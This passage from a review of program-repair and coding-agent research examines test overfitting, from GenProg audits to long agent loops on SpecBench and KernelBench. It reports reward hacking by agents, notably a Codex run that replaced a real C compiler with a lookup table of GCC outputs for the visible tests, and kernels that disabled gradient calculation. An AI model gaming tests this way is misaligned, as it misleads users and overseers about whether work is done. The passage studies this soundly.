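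The audit also covered two tools related to GenProg, RSRepair and AE. RSRepair replaces the genetic search with random search, and AE tries all single-edit patches, skipping those it recognises as equivalent.

| Tool | Defects tried | Reported as fixed | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
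| Kali | 105 | n/a | 27 | 3 |

For RSRepair, Qi and colleagues looked only at the first five patches per defect. All but one of the correct patches from the three older tools were deletions. The exception, from AE, fixed PHP's handling of web addresses by copying an existing `if` statement to another place in the code, which had the same effect as the developers' own fix.

Qi and colleagues use Kali as a baseline and don't recommend it for repairing programs. Kali cannot write any new logic, yet it can satisfy the tests for 27 defects, so passing those tests is very little evidence of a repair. The same method would work on any completion check, by measuring how well a deliberately useless strategy does before treating a pass as evidence.

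### The rerun with better tests

Strengthening the checks did not lead GenProg to correct patches. Qi and colleagues corrected the PHP harness, rewrote the 73 libtiff scripts to compare images or their metadata with the correct ones, and added tests that exposed every plausible but wrong GenProg patch. They then repeated each run that had ended in a wrong patch, using the same random seed. GenProg produced 13 new patches for two of the defects, all of them wrong. After Qi and colleagues added two more tests to catch those, GenProg produced no patches.

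In the notation used earlier for independent attempts, this is a task where *c*, the chance that an attempt is correct, is zero or close to it. When *c* is zero, the correct share of accepted programs, *c*/(*c* + *w*), is zero however small *w* becomes. Better tests lower *w*, so the loop ends with no patch instead of a wrong one. A developer should prefer that, since they then know the bug is still there. But tests can only reject candidates, so stronger tests lead to correct programs only if the search proposes some.

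There is decent evidence that GenProg's search space lacked the correct patches. Long and Rinard analysed SPR, a later repair tool whose search space contains correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects. Only three of those patches are also in GenProg's space. GenProg can insert a statement only if the same program already contains it word for word, including the variable names. Qi and colleagues cite an earlier study by Martinez and others of more than 7,000 human commits in six projects, which found that existing lines of code would have sufficed for only 3% to 17% of the commits.

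Failing to find a correct repair doesn't prove that the search space contained none. Each trial examined several hundred patches at most. For most of the defects, the unpatched program already passed every test but one, so a partial repair scored no better than no patch, and the genetic algorithm had little to guide it. RSRepair's reported results fit this explanation, since its random search found patches faster than GenProg did. Qi and colleagues suggest both a lack of correct repairs in the search space and a poorly guided search as explanations, but their rerun can't distinguish between the two.

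### The same inspection on Java bugs

The audit might have found a problem specific to GenProg's benchmark, which consisted of C programs, some with very thin test suites. In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java*, Martinez, Durieux and colleagues (2016) repeated the audit on 224 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects that had more modern tests. They ran jGenProg and jKali, which are Java versions of GenProg and Kali, and Nopol, which replaces faulty conditions with new ones computed to make the tests pass. The tools found 84 patches, covering 47 of the bugs.

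| Tool | Patches | Correct | Incorrect | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jGenProg | 27 | 5 | 18 | 4 |
| jKali | 22 | 1 | 18 | 3 |
| Nopol | 35 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Total | 84 | 11 | 61 | 12 |

Between 13% and 27% of the accepted Java patches were correct, depending on the 12 undecided cases, compared with under 5% of GenProg's plausible patches for C. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the language, because the bugs, tests and tool settings also differed. Weak proxies can't explain the Java result, and GenProg's random edits can't either, because most of Nopol's patches were also wrong.

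A method in a mathematics library was supposed to return an array of random samples, but it crashed on certain mixtures of data types. jKali deleted the line that put the samples into the array, so the method stopped crashing but returned an array without any samples in it. The patch passed the test that had exposed the crash because that test checked only that the array had length 1.

Other wrong patches overfitted more narrowly. If the failing test used a 2 × 2 matrix, the patch might handle only matrices of that size. Copying existing code does sometimes work, though. jGenProg fixed one bug by replacing a method call with a different call from the same class, exactly as the developers had done.

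### How much the verdicts can bear

Showing that a patch is wrong is easier than showing that it is correct. Qi and colleagues have a failing test for every patch they call wrong, and they confirmed that the developers' version passes each new test they wrote. Two of the auditors, Long and Rinard, were building rival repair tools at the time, so it matters that anyone who doubts the verdict can run the tests.

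To call a patch correct, someone has to read it and judge that it always behaves as the developers' fix does. Appearances can mislead in both directions. For example, Nopol's repair of a stopwatch class looks like nonsense because it compares the stop time, a number of milliseconds, with a constant that stands for the state "running". The repair works because the constant is 1 and the stop time is −1 whenever the stopwatch is running, so Martinez and colleagues were right to count it as correct.

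The developers' fixes are an imperfect standard too. Martinez and colleagues assumed that all the developers' fixes in Defects4J were correct, but Le Goues and colleagues cite a survey of 2,000 operating-system fixes in which 14% to 24% were wrong.

Inspection is also slow, taking more than ten full days for the 84 Java patches. One researcher judged each patch and then discussed the reasoning with a second, and they marked the patch "unknown" if they disagreed or lacked the expertise. Nobody knows how often two inspectors would have reached different verdicts, because no second person judged the patches independently. The researchers may also have been biased because they had written all three tools, though that should, if anything, have made them lenient.

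Inspecting accepted patches can establish what share of them is wrong and often how each one passed, but even a perfect inspection couldn't establish whether a shorter search would have let fewer wrong patches through, because inspectors examine the runs without changing them. Only the rerun deliberately changed something, and it changed the harness and the tests together.

### What GenProg's authors say, and whether wrong patches are useful

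The audit's main finding was slow to spread. In a letter to *Communications of the ACM* responding to a December 2019 article on program repair, Rinard complained that GenProg's developers had known about the problems since autumn 2014 and had not corrected their websites. The project's own page, squaresLab's *Evolutionary Program Repair*, gives the result as 55 out of 105 bugs. Rinard added that Prophet, which he called the best tool on this benchmark, produced correct patches for 18 of the 69 genuine bugs and, for another 21, wrong patches that passed the tests.

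In their retrospective on GenProg, *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) dispute the standard of correctness more than the counts. They accept that tests are only a partial specification, but they consider comparison with the developers' fix too strict. GenProg stopped a denial-of-service attack on OpenLDAP, a directory server, by removing a faulty loop, which also left the server unable to handle request tags above 127. The developers' fix has no such limit, but OpenLDAP defines only 30 tags, so the two versions behave identically in practice.

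This is a fair objection to any audit that marks down a patch for being different. It has less force against Qi and colleagues, who could point, for each wrong patch, to an input on which it fails. Their tests don't establish how often anyone would supply such an input.

Le Goues and colleagues also defend some deletions. In a 2012 case study, they replayed recorded traffic to a web server after GenProg closed a security hole in PHP's text-replacement function. A patch of this kind can disable the replacement of single characters. Even so, the share of PHP requests whose response changed by even one byte was not statistically different from zero. They argue that losing a little-used feature may be acceptable if the hole is severe and no human operator is available. That seems right for the case they describe, but replaying ordinary traffic is a poor test of a patch like the one that removed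 libtiff's overflow check. Ordinary users don't send the malicious image, so the replay would show no problem.

Their other argument concerns patches that a developer reads before using. They originally pictured GenProg's patches this way, and thought that even a wrong one might save time by providing ideas. Kali's results give this some support. Of its 24 plausible but wrong patches, 13 changed the same line as the developers' fix, and five more changed the same function. Qi and colleagues judged only one of the 24 uninformative, but they could see the real fix, and they didn't test whether the patches helped anyone who hadn't found it yet.

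A 2024 study that Le Goues and colleagues cite looked at people debugging. Correct suggestions greatly improved their odds of success compared with having only the tests. Overfitted suggestions reduced the odds, though by less than correct ones raised them. Whether a tool helps overall therefore depends on its mix of correct and overfitted suggestions, and GenProg's plausible patches included 21 wrong ones for every correct one.

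## Repair experiments with a second, independent test suite

Three repair tools produced the same patch for a bug in a Java charting library. One tool's developers judged the patch correct, another's judged it wrong, and Martinez and colleagues, who had built the third, marked it "unknown". A panel of outside engineers then judged it wrong. For *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019), Ye, Martinez and Monperrus discussed the patch again with the two teams that had marked it wrong or unknown, and both teams agreed that it was correct.

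Researchers can avoid such disputes by using two independent suites, one visible to the tool during the repair and the other held out to score the result. If the held-out tests are sound, a patch that fails one is wrong, whatever anybody thinks of the code. Scoring is also automatic, so researchers can repeat a repair thousands of times and change one condition at a time.

### 998 buggy student programs

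Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) used this design in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* to test GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, the random-search tool also known as RSRepair. One of the four researchers, Claire Le Goues, had helped create GenProg. The team needed many faulty programs that each had two good test suites, and found them in a beginners' C course at the University of California, Davis. Students had submitted 998 distinct buggy programs for six small assignments, such as finding the median of three numbers, with model solutions of 13 to 24 lines.

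For each assignment, the instructor wrote six to nine tests from the requirements. Smith and colleagues made a second suite of six to ten tests with KLEE, a tool that generates inputs to reach a program's different branches. They ran KLEE on the model solution and added tests by hand where it missed a branch.

The main experiment gave the repair tools the instructor's tests and held out KLEE's. Each tool tried to repair 778 programs that passed some of the instructor's tests and failed others. For each program, it made 20 attempts with the full suite and 20 with each of three smaller samples, for a total of 62,240 attempts per tool. GenProg found an accepted patch for 60% of the programs and TrpAutoRepair for 57%.

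For both tools, the median accepted patch passed 75% of the held-out tests, 25 points below its pass rate on the visible tests. The mean pass rates on the held-out tests were 68.7% for GenProg and 72.1% for TrpAutoRepair.

These figures don't show whether the patches helped, because the buggy programs already passed some held-out tests. Smith and colleagues therefore compared each program's score before and after repair. The better a program already was, the less TrpAutoRepair improved it, and nearly right programs often came out worse. GenProg's average effect was close to zero for programs that had passed at least three quarters of the visible tests. This is partly because a program that passes nine tests out of ten can gain only one but can lose nine. But most software that needs repair is nearly right, so this case matters most in practice.

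### How a repair made a program worse

One student's median function passed five of KLEE's six tests and six of the instructor's seven. It did not handle inputs such as (8, 2, 6), where the third number is the median and the first is larger than the second.

With KLEE's tests visible, GenProg found a patch that raised the visible score from five of six to six of six but lowered the held-out score from six of seven to five of seven. The patched function returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. That is right for (8, 2, 6) but wrong for (6, 2, 8), where it returns 8. The third number is the median in the only KLEE test where the second number is smaller than the first. Three of the instructor's tests also have a second number smaller than the first, and the patched function fails two of them.

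KLEE's six tests reach every branch of the model solution, so a bad patch can pass a suite with full branch coverage.

With a different random seed, GenProg found a second patch, which returns the third number only when neither of the other two is the median. Smith and colleagues object to some equality checks left over from the student's code, but these are harmless, because when two of three numbers are equal, that value is the median. The second patch is correct for every input. Both patches pass the visible tests, so the random seed would have determined which one the student received.

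### More tests, different tests and human programmers

When Smith and colleagues gave the tools 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the instructor's tests, patches made with more tests passed more of the held-out ones. The trend was statistically significant for both tools but explained little of the variation between patches. They call this an effect of coverage, although they varied the number of tests and did not measure how much code those tests reached. The smallest samples had two or three tests.

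The origin of the tests appeared to matter more. Smith and colleagues swapped the suites, so that KLEE's tests guided the repair and the instructor's tests scored it. *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects* (Motwani, Soto and colleagues, 2020) summarizes the results: patches made with the instructor's tests passed about 80% of the held-out tests, and patches made with KLEE's passed about 50%. But the swap also changed the scoring suite, so if the instructor's tests are harder to pass, patches made with KLEE's tests would score lower even if they were just as good. The tools also patched different programs in the two conditions.

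The students had worked in a similar loop. They could submit as often as they liked before the deadline, and each time they learned how many of the instructor's tests had passed, but not what the tests were. Their grade depended on that number. Their final programs overfitted too, and the difference between their held-out scores and the tools' was not statistically significant. This does not show that people and tools overfit equally, especially as the students' scores varied more. But although the students had read the requirements, which neither tool could do, some of them stopped at programs that did well on the visible tests and failed held-out ones.

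Smith and colleagues also tried to cancel out the errors by voting. When a tool had found at least three patches for a program, they took the most common output among the patched versions. Voting did no better than a single patch when the repair had used the instructor's tests. With KLEE's tests, it helped TrpAutoRepair, but only negligibly. Motwani and colleagues also found no benefit from voting among patches for Java bugs. Patches produced separately using the same tests apparently tend to fail on the same inputs.

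### The repetition on real Java projects

Motwani and colleagues ran four tools on 357 bugs from five Java projects in Defects4J. Besides GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, they used two tools that draw on how people fix bugs. Par applies 12 templates based on developers' past fixes, and SimFix combines patterns from past fixes with similar code from the same project.

The developers' own tests guided the repairs. Motwani and colleagues generated the held-out suites with EvoSuite, a test generator, which recorded how the developers' fixed version behaves. They scored patches for a bug only if the generated tests ran every statement in the methods the developers had changed and at least 80% of the statements in the changed classes. Of the 106 bugs that at least one tool had patched, 71 qualified, with a median of 648 held-out tests each.

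| Tool | Bugs patched | Patches that passed every held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 13.7% | 24.3% |
| Par | 10.6% | 13.8% |
| SimFix | 19.0% | 46.1% |
| TrpAutoRepair | 12.3% | 19.5% |

The 75% from the student programs is the share of tests that a typical patch passed, so it isn't comparable with the right-hand column. By that measure, the Java patches passed about 96% of the held-out tests on average, but the buggy versions already passed 98.3%. Motwani and colleagues therefore compared the best patch that each tool had found for each bug with the unrepaired program. The held-out score stayed the same or fell in 65% of cases, including 28% in which it fell.

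The effect of coverage did not hold up when Motwani and colleagues tested it on 45 of the bugs. They built visible suites with different levels of statement coverage, always including the tests that exposed the bug. Higher coverage was associated with slightly lower held-out scores for GenProg, Par and SimFix, and had no detectable effect for TrpAutoRepair. The largest effect was for Par, which scored about 5 points lower with 50 more points of coverage. Larger suites were associated with higher scores for all four tools, but this effect was also tiny.

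Motwani and colleagues seem to go too far when they infer that improving the tests used for repair is unlikely to produce better patches. Statement coverage measures how much code the tests run, not whether they would detect a wrong result. Most scores were also close to 100%, which left little room for improvement. And because the analysis covers only accepted patches, the average score may not show the improvement if better tests make a tool return no patch instead of a wrong one, as happened when Qi and colleagues reran GenProg.

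The evidence favoring human-written tests was stronger. This time Motwani and colleagues compared the two kinds of test on the same bugs, and the developers' tests led to clearly better patches for GenProg (12 bugs) and TrpAutoRepair (13 bugs). The result was the opposite for Par, but it was based on only two bugs.

### Repair by constraint solving

All these tools propose changes and then test them. Le, Thung and colleagues (2018), in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, studied tools that instead calculate a repair from the tests. Their main subject, Angelix, works roughly as follows:

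1. It picks out expressions in the code that are likely to be faulty and treats the value of each as unknown.
2. It works out which values would make selected tests pass.
3. A constraint solver builds new expressions that produce those values, staying as close to the original code as possible.
4. Angelix runs the full visible suite. If a test fails, it adds that test to the ones it calculates from and continues the search.

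The calculation is exact, but different expressions can still pass the tests. In an example from Le and colleagues, an expression has to equal 1 when *x* is 1 and *y* is 2. Both *y* − *x* and *x* satisfy this, though they differ on most other inputs. If the original code was *x* − *y*, Angelix would probably choose *y* − *x* because it keeps the minus sign. That is a sensible guess about what the programmer meant, but the test provides no evidence for it over *x*.

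On the student programs, 61 of Angelix's 81 patches (75%) failed at least one held-out test. On Codeflaws, a collection of bugs from programming contests, 44 of 81 (54%) did. An older tool, SemFix, and versions of Angelix with two other solvers did worse on both sets. *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (2026) also reports that most generated patches overfit, whatever the repair method.

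The overfitting rate still depends on the method. On the contest programs, 54% of the patches from Angelix's own solver overfitted, compared with 84% and 87% for the two substitutes, although all three worked from the same visible tests. Le and colleagues suggest that the substitutes did worse because they ignored the original expression.

They also varied the number of visible tests and concluded that it made little difference. The share of Angelix patches that failed a held-out test, calculated from their counts, was:

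| Visible tests used | 25% | 50% | 75% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student programs | 84% | 81% | 79% | 75% |
| Contest programs | 88% | 82% | 79% | 54% |

Le and colleagues report 94% for half the tests on the student programs, but their counts (60 of 74) come to 81%. With that corrected, the rate falls at every step in both rows, which fits Smith and colleagues' finding that more tests help. The evidence is weak because the contest programs had only about three visible tests each and the tools patched different programs at each step.

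Adding a single test can lead a repair tool to a correct repair instead of a wrong one. For one faulty median function, Angelix produced a wrong repair from the input (6, 2, 8). When it also had (8, 2, 6), it produced a correct one.

Human-written tests had no clear advantage here. Angelix overfitted about as often with KLEE's tests as with the instructor's, while the rate for the two substitute solvers rose from about 80% to about 95%. The origin of the tests therefore seems to matter more for some tools than for others.

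### Generating extra tests before the repair

If more tests help, a developer could generate some before starting the repair, but each test needs a correct expected output. Smith and colleagues and Motwani and colleagues took these outputs from a correct program, whereas a developer fixing a bug has only the faulty one. Tests generated from the faulty program record its current behaviour, including the bug. *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an addition function that subtracts when its first number is 10. A generator could derive the correct test 5 + 5 = 10 from this function, but also the false test 10 + 8 = 2.

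Their method, UnsatGuided, tries to filter out the false tests. It starts with a patch that Nopol made from the developers' tests, then adds generated tests one at a time and reruns Nopol after each. It keeps a test if Nopol still finds a patch within twice the original time, and otherwise drops it, assuming the test probably contradicts the developers' tests.

Yu and colleagues tried this on 224 Defects4J bugs. Nopol alone could patch 42 of them. To score the patches, they used the developers' fixed versions to correct wrong expected results in the generated tests. The corrected tests exposed faults in 26 of the 42 original patches. Of those 26, 19 broke something that had worked before, 13 fixed the bug for only some inputs, and six did both.

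UnsatGuided reduced the new breakage in 16 of the 19 cases. It did almost nothing for the incomplete fixes, improving two and making two others worse. An incomplete fix fails on inputs that the original program also got wrong, and the generated tests have the wrong expected outputs for those inputs. Tests generated from existing code can therefore protect behaviour that already works, but they contain no information about what the broken part should do.

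Few patches became fully correct. Nopol by itself produced two correct patches, and Yu and colleagues found one more when they checked a sample of the new patches by hand.

### What the second suite misses

No generated test failed on the other 16 Nopol patches, but Yu and colleagues read them and found that 14 were wrong. Even with hundreds or thousands of generated tests per bug, the tests had caught only 26 of the 40 wrong patches, or 65%. Ye and colleagues found a similar rate in a larger collection of 638 patches from 14 tools, where tests generated from the developers' fixes caught 274 of the 381 patches that people had judged wrong, or 72%.

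A second suite can even miss the original bug. Motwani and colleagues generated tests from the correct version of each program, but for 31 of 68 bugs, none of those tests failed on the buggy version. Scoring with such a suite would count the unrepaired program as correct. SimFix's 46.1% is therefore best read as an upper limit on its share of correct patches.

Errors in the other direction are rarer. In Ye and colleagues' collection, the generated tests wrongly rejected 6 of 257 patches, in three cases because of a peculiarity or flaw in the developers' own fix. The tests also exposed ten wrong patches that earlier researchers had judged correct. Similarly, Yu and colleagues found that three of the five Nopol patches that Martinez and colleagues had accepted by inspection failed generated tests, and a second reading confirmed that those three were wrong. The odd-looking stopwatch repair was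 one of the two that passed. Inspection and held-out tests miss different mistakes, so a careful study needs both.

The tools are also old and could not read a specification, so the percentages above are a poor guide to what a current agent would do. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) found, however, that repairs by language models still overfit. Researchers disagree about how much overfitting matters. *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models* (2025) cites an analysis that found it less of a problem than researchers had assumed, and so mainly counts patches that pass the tests. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) describes relying on tests alone as common in AI research and warns that it can miss wrong patches.

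Another weakness of the experiments with student and contest programs is that the programs are tiny. With ten held-out tests, a single failure lowers the score by ten percentage points, and a 20-line program has few features for a patch to break. The Java study avoids this problem, but its developers' tests varied too little to isolate the effect of coverage. None of the four experiments compared a short search with a long one on the same bugs.

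## Experiments that lengthen the loop

To measure the effect of extra rounds, researchers have to keep the model, the task and the tests fixed, let the loop run longer, and score the program on held-out tests as it changes. Few experiments do all of this, and the best-controlled ones use very short programs.

### Repair rounds on short programs

In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven language models up to five attempts at each problem in HumanEval and MBPP, the two sets of short Python tasks that Stroebl and colleagues had used. After each failure, the model received its previous program and the error message. Pass rates rose by 5 to 17 points on HumanEval and by 16 to 30 points on MBPP, and the first two repairs accounted for 76% to 95% of the gain.

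The same tests supplied the feedback and the score, so every program that passed them counted as correct. This is a serious weakness on these benchmarks, because Stroebl and colleagues found many wrong programs among those that passed the original tests. The models repaired about 77% of name errors, such as a reference to a variable that doesn't exist, but only about 45% of assertion errors, where the program runs but gives the wrong answer. Logic mistakes therefore make up a larger share of the failures that remain in later rounds, and a model can hide such a mistake by writing a special case for the tested input.

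Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, allowed up to ten repairs in six setups, using three inexpensive models. Most of the gains came in the first three or four rounds, and further gains had almost disappeared by the seventh. They ran the full held-out suite after every round for one tool, LDB, which they used to translate code between programming languages. The first repair raised the held-out pass rate by 32% on average, and the other nine together raised it by about another 4%. The average pass rate never fell from one round to the next.

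This comes close to testing loop length directly, and it found no harm from longer loops. However, the tasks were small, and Kiecker and colleagues did not repeat every run. They also report LDB's pass rate on the held-out tests but not on the visible ones, so the gap between the two could have widened while both rates rose.

Another of their comparisons used OpenCodeInterpreter, a tool that writes code from a description. Its opening prompt normally includes the tests, and its first repair raised the completion rate by only 5%. In a version that received test results only after a failure, the first repair raised the completion rate almost tenfold. So a large gain from repair may simply mean that the model has learned what the tests require.

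### Search steps on large programs

SpecBench tests longer loops on whole systems, such as databases and emulators. Zhao and colleagues gave each agent a written specification, starter code with unfinished functions, and visible tests of single features. They held out tests of combined features. A reference program passes both sets, so a perfect score is possible on every task. In about 2,000 runs, a controller repeatedly gave the agent up to ten minutes (twenty for compilers) to improve the program. They then compared the gap between visible and held-out scores at each step.

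More steps did not close the gap. The typical gap, the average of the middle half of the runs, stayed above zero throughout. For Codex and Claude Code, the gap started fairly small and grew in the later steps. For OpenCode, an open-source agent tested with several other models, it was larger for most of the search. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, often grew as the search went on.

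The gap can grow even as the program improves. Starter code that passes nothing has a gap of zero, as does a perfect program. An agent that goes from 0% on both suites to 90% on the visible tests and 60% on the held-out ones has made the program far better, but the gap has grown to 30 points. The same growth is more worrying late in a run, because once the visible score is close to 100%, the gap can grow only if the held-out score falls. Zhao and colleagues plot the gap at each step without the two scores behind it, so their curves don't show how often the held-out score fell. The curves are still evidence against the hope that agents, given enough time, reliably turn a brittle start into a sound system.

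### What the controller keeps

Autoresearch keeps the version with the best visible score so far, so misleading scores should affect it more than Linear, which returns the last version. With Codex, Autoresearch did have the largest gap of the three controllers, and the tree search, AIDE, had the best held-out score. With OpenCode, AIDE had the largest gap and the other two did better. With Claude Code, the choice of controller hardly mattered, since all three ended with gaps of 43 to 48 points.

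Autoresearch's typical gap stayed flatter over time than those of AIDE and Linear, which adds to the mixed results. The controllers have no consistent ranking, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the controller matters less than the model's ability. The averages therefore give only patchy support to the prediction that selecting by score widens the gap.

One run shows how selection can do harm. Codex, writing a C compiler under AIDE, had produced a genuine one of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests. Later in the search, Codex compiled the visible test programs with GCC, which was already on the machine, and stored what they printed in a 2,900-line table. The new "compiler" computes a short fingerprint of the source code it receives, looks up the matching output, and produces a program that prints it.

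This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out tests. The agent's table was a deliberate shortcut, since writing a compiler does not require recording another compiler's answers to the tests. The AIDE controller then chose this version over the genuine compiler as the final result because its visible score was higher. If the search had ended with the genuine compiler, the user would have received an unfinished program and a test report showing that it was unfinished.

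### A hundred steps of optimisation

The same group's earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, ran the loop for 100 steps on tasks where the goal is to improve a score. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted each task three times using tree search.

In the 43 tasks from KernelBench, the agent had to speed up a GPU kernel, a small program that does one calculation on a graphics processor. The visible score measured the kernel's speed on its own, and the hidden score measured the speed of training a whole model that used it. The ten tasks from ALE-Bench were optimisation problems such as scheduling and packing, with a limited set of visible cases and a full hidden set.

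Zhao and colleagues counted a run as reward hacking if it improved the visible score but not the hidden one. 73.8% of the KernelBench runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs met this definition. On KernelBench, the gap between the share of tasks with a visible improvement and the share with a real one grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. They don't report how this gap changed on ALE-Bench.

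This is stronger evidence than the SpecBench curves that a longer search can widen the gap between apparent and real success. But the definition of hacking also covers honest work. If an agent doubles the speed of a kernel that takes up 2% of training time, training takes only 1% less time. Ordinary variation between measurements could easily hide that gain, and the run would count as hacking even though the kernel's speedup is real. Zhao and colleagues also give examples of less legitimate improvements, such as switching off the gradient calculation that training needs or handling only a narrow range of input shapes. The percentages include both kinds. The widening gap also doesn't show that real successes became rarer, since apparent successes may just have increased faster.

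Zhao and colleagues tried a remedy they call retrospection. From time to time, the model reviews its search history, including the code changes and scores, and judges whether it has been exploiting the benchmark. If it finds signs of this, the criticism goes into its later prompts. The tests and scoring stay the same. The table gives the share of runs that counted as hacking, averaged over the three models.

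| When the model reviews its search | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

The same rule gave the best result on KernelBench and the worst on ALE-Bench. It is also unclear why reviewing 15% of steps would help on KernelBench when reviewing 10% or 20% does not. Some of the differences may be chance, especially on ALE-Bench, where there were only ten problems. At best, self-review helps in some settings that a developer couldn't identify in advance. The controller still selected by the visible score, so a model that recognised an exploit could counter the selection rule only through its own prompts.

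### Larger programs are a separate question

SpecBench's most prominent result is that the gap grows with the size of the task, which Zhao and colleagues call its horizon. The 90th-percentile gap rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program (28 points in the abstract). They report a worst-case gap of 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000. These numbers don't show what happens when an agent spends more rounds on the same program.

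Even as a finding about size, the trend is loose, with program length accounting for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Zhao and colleagues point out that some small tasks involve difficult interactions between features, while some large ones divide neatly into parts.

The large tasks differ from the small ones in other ways besides having thinner tests. Seven of the nine shortest tasks are in Python, while all the long ones are in C or Go. The time limit per step was the same for a 1,500-line parser as for a 110,000-line operating-system kernel, so agents had far less time per line on the kernel. Some scores are also coarse. The SQL database has 15 visible tests and 11 held-out ones, so a single held-out failure lowers the score by nine points.

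Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to interactions between features, which multiply faster than the tests of single features as a system grows. This seems likely to explain part of the trend, but SpecBench can't separate it from the effects of differences in language, time and test density. An experiment could separate them by varying the number of tests and the time allowed for a single program.

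### Gaming the tests or failing to build the system

A wide gap looks the same whether an agent avoided the work or couldn't do it. Zhao and colleagues inspected the generated programs and found that deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. Many more of the failures were programs that had isolated features or didn't handle unusual cases.

In the SQL database task, for example, agents often wrote separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. Each part passed its own tests, but the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join because the parts had no common record of which columns existed. One such database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues accept that this agent wasn't deliberately cheating, although they include its 65-point gap in their measure of reward hacking.

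Differences between models also suggest that ability matters. Weaker and stronger models scored almost equally well on the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the held-out tests. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as weaker models hacking more. A simpler explanation is that building features that work together is harder than building them one at a time, and the visible tests are too easy to show which models can do it. In a further experiment, they made tests of combined features visible, and the gap shrank on some tasks and grew on others. This is consistent with some failures coming from missing feedback and others from missing ability.

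Carlini's C compiler is a useful comparison because its makers developed it with a different test suite from SpecBench's. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of the gap comes from the compiler accepting invalid C programs, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The suite its makers used contained only valid programs. Of SpecBench's 299 held-out compiler tests, 61 check whether the compiler rejects invalid code, while the 46 visible tests cover ordinary language features.

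So a program can have a sizeable gap on SpecBench even if nobody optimised it for SpecBench's visible tests. This case is better described as a blind spot shared by two test suites than as reward hacking under human supervision, which is how Zhao and colleagues treat it. The median gap for agents that built the compiler under AIDE was 55 points. The difference is only weak evidence that optimising against the visible tests widens the gap, because Carlini's project was a much larger effort and half of the held-out tests came from the suite his compiler already passed.

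A better baseline would be an agent that works from the same specification without any visible tests. If its program had almost as large a gap, most of the gap would reflect how much harder the held-out tests are. If the gap were much smaller, the visible tests would be leading agents to less sound designs. SpecBench includes no such runs, so its gap is a good measure of how far a visible score can mislead a developer but does little to explain why.

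### Longer loops that produce better results

Longer searches can also improve scores on data that the agent never sees. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that train machine-learning models for past Kaggle contests. Earlier agents of this kind had seemed to overfit. During a long search, their validation scores kept improving while their results on the final test data stalled or got worse.

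Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected that the scoring was at fault. In earlier systems, agents could report their own scores, and bugs could inflate them. Different candidates could also face different random splits of the data, so a weak candidate could survive because it had an easy split. AIRA2 uses the same split for every candidate. The agent trains on 80% of the labelled data, a separate program scores each candidate on another 10%, and the controller uses the last 10% only to choose the final entry. The agent receives each candidate's score but not the answers used to compute it.

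With this arrangement, tripling the time from 24 to 72 hours raised the average entry's rank slightly, from above 81.5% of the human contestants' entries to above 83.1%. From this and their other comparisons, Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noise in the scoring had caused most of the apparent overfitting. Because eight workers searched in parallel, the extra time allowed more candidates as well as more rounds of refinement.

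The contrast with KernelBench may come from the kind of error in each check. AIRA2's search score is measured on a random sample of the same data as its training set, so a model that scores well will usually do well on similar data. Timing a kernel in isolation doesn't measure how it behaves inside a larger program, and averaging more timings can't fix that. Extra search is safer when the score is a fair sample of the goal than when it omits part of the goal, although repeated selection can still favor solutions that score well by chance on a small sample.

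The most direct evidence that a longer loop helps coding agents comes from *LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 112 large tasks drawn from university courses, software projects and research code. Each task has parts that depend on one another, and an agent completes it only if the tests for every part pass at the end. Li and colleagues ran agents with and without an outer loop that starts a new session on the files left by the last one, by default for up to three rounds.

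| Agent and model | Tasks completed without outer loop | Tasks completed with outer loop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 19 of 112 | 28 of 112 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 16 of 112 | 24 of 112 |

Every other combination of agent and model also completed more tasks with the outer loop, except one that completed none either way. Independent attempts helped much less. When Li and colleagues ran Opus 4.7 three separate times with the outer loop, it completed 30 tasks at least once, only two more than in a single run. On tasks like these, continuing unfinished work seems to help far more than starting again.

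These gains are on tests that the agents could read and run for each part, so some of the extra completions may be false positives. LoopsBench has no held-out suite that would expose them. Still, overfitting does not easily explain a low completion rate before the restarts, because the agents had left required parts undone and another session gave them the chance to finish.

During longer work, agents also broke parts they had already finished. Li and colleagues kept rerunning the tests for finished parts and recorded each time a passing test began to fail. This happened in all four kinds of loop they examined closely, on average between 0.13 and 0.36 times per run. The loop that used the most sessions and memory resets had the highest completion rate, at 24%, and the one that used the fewest, a Ralph loop, had the lowest, at 8%. The four loops ran different models and not all of them had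 the same set of tasks, so this difference can't be attributed to length.

### Agents that stop too early

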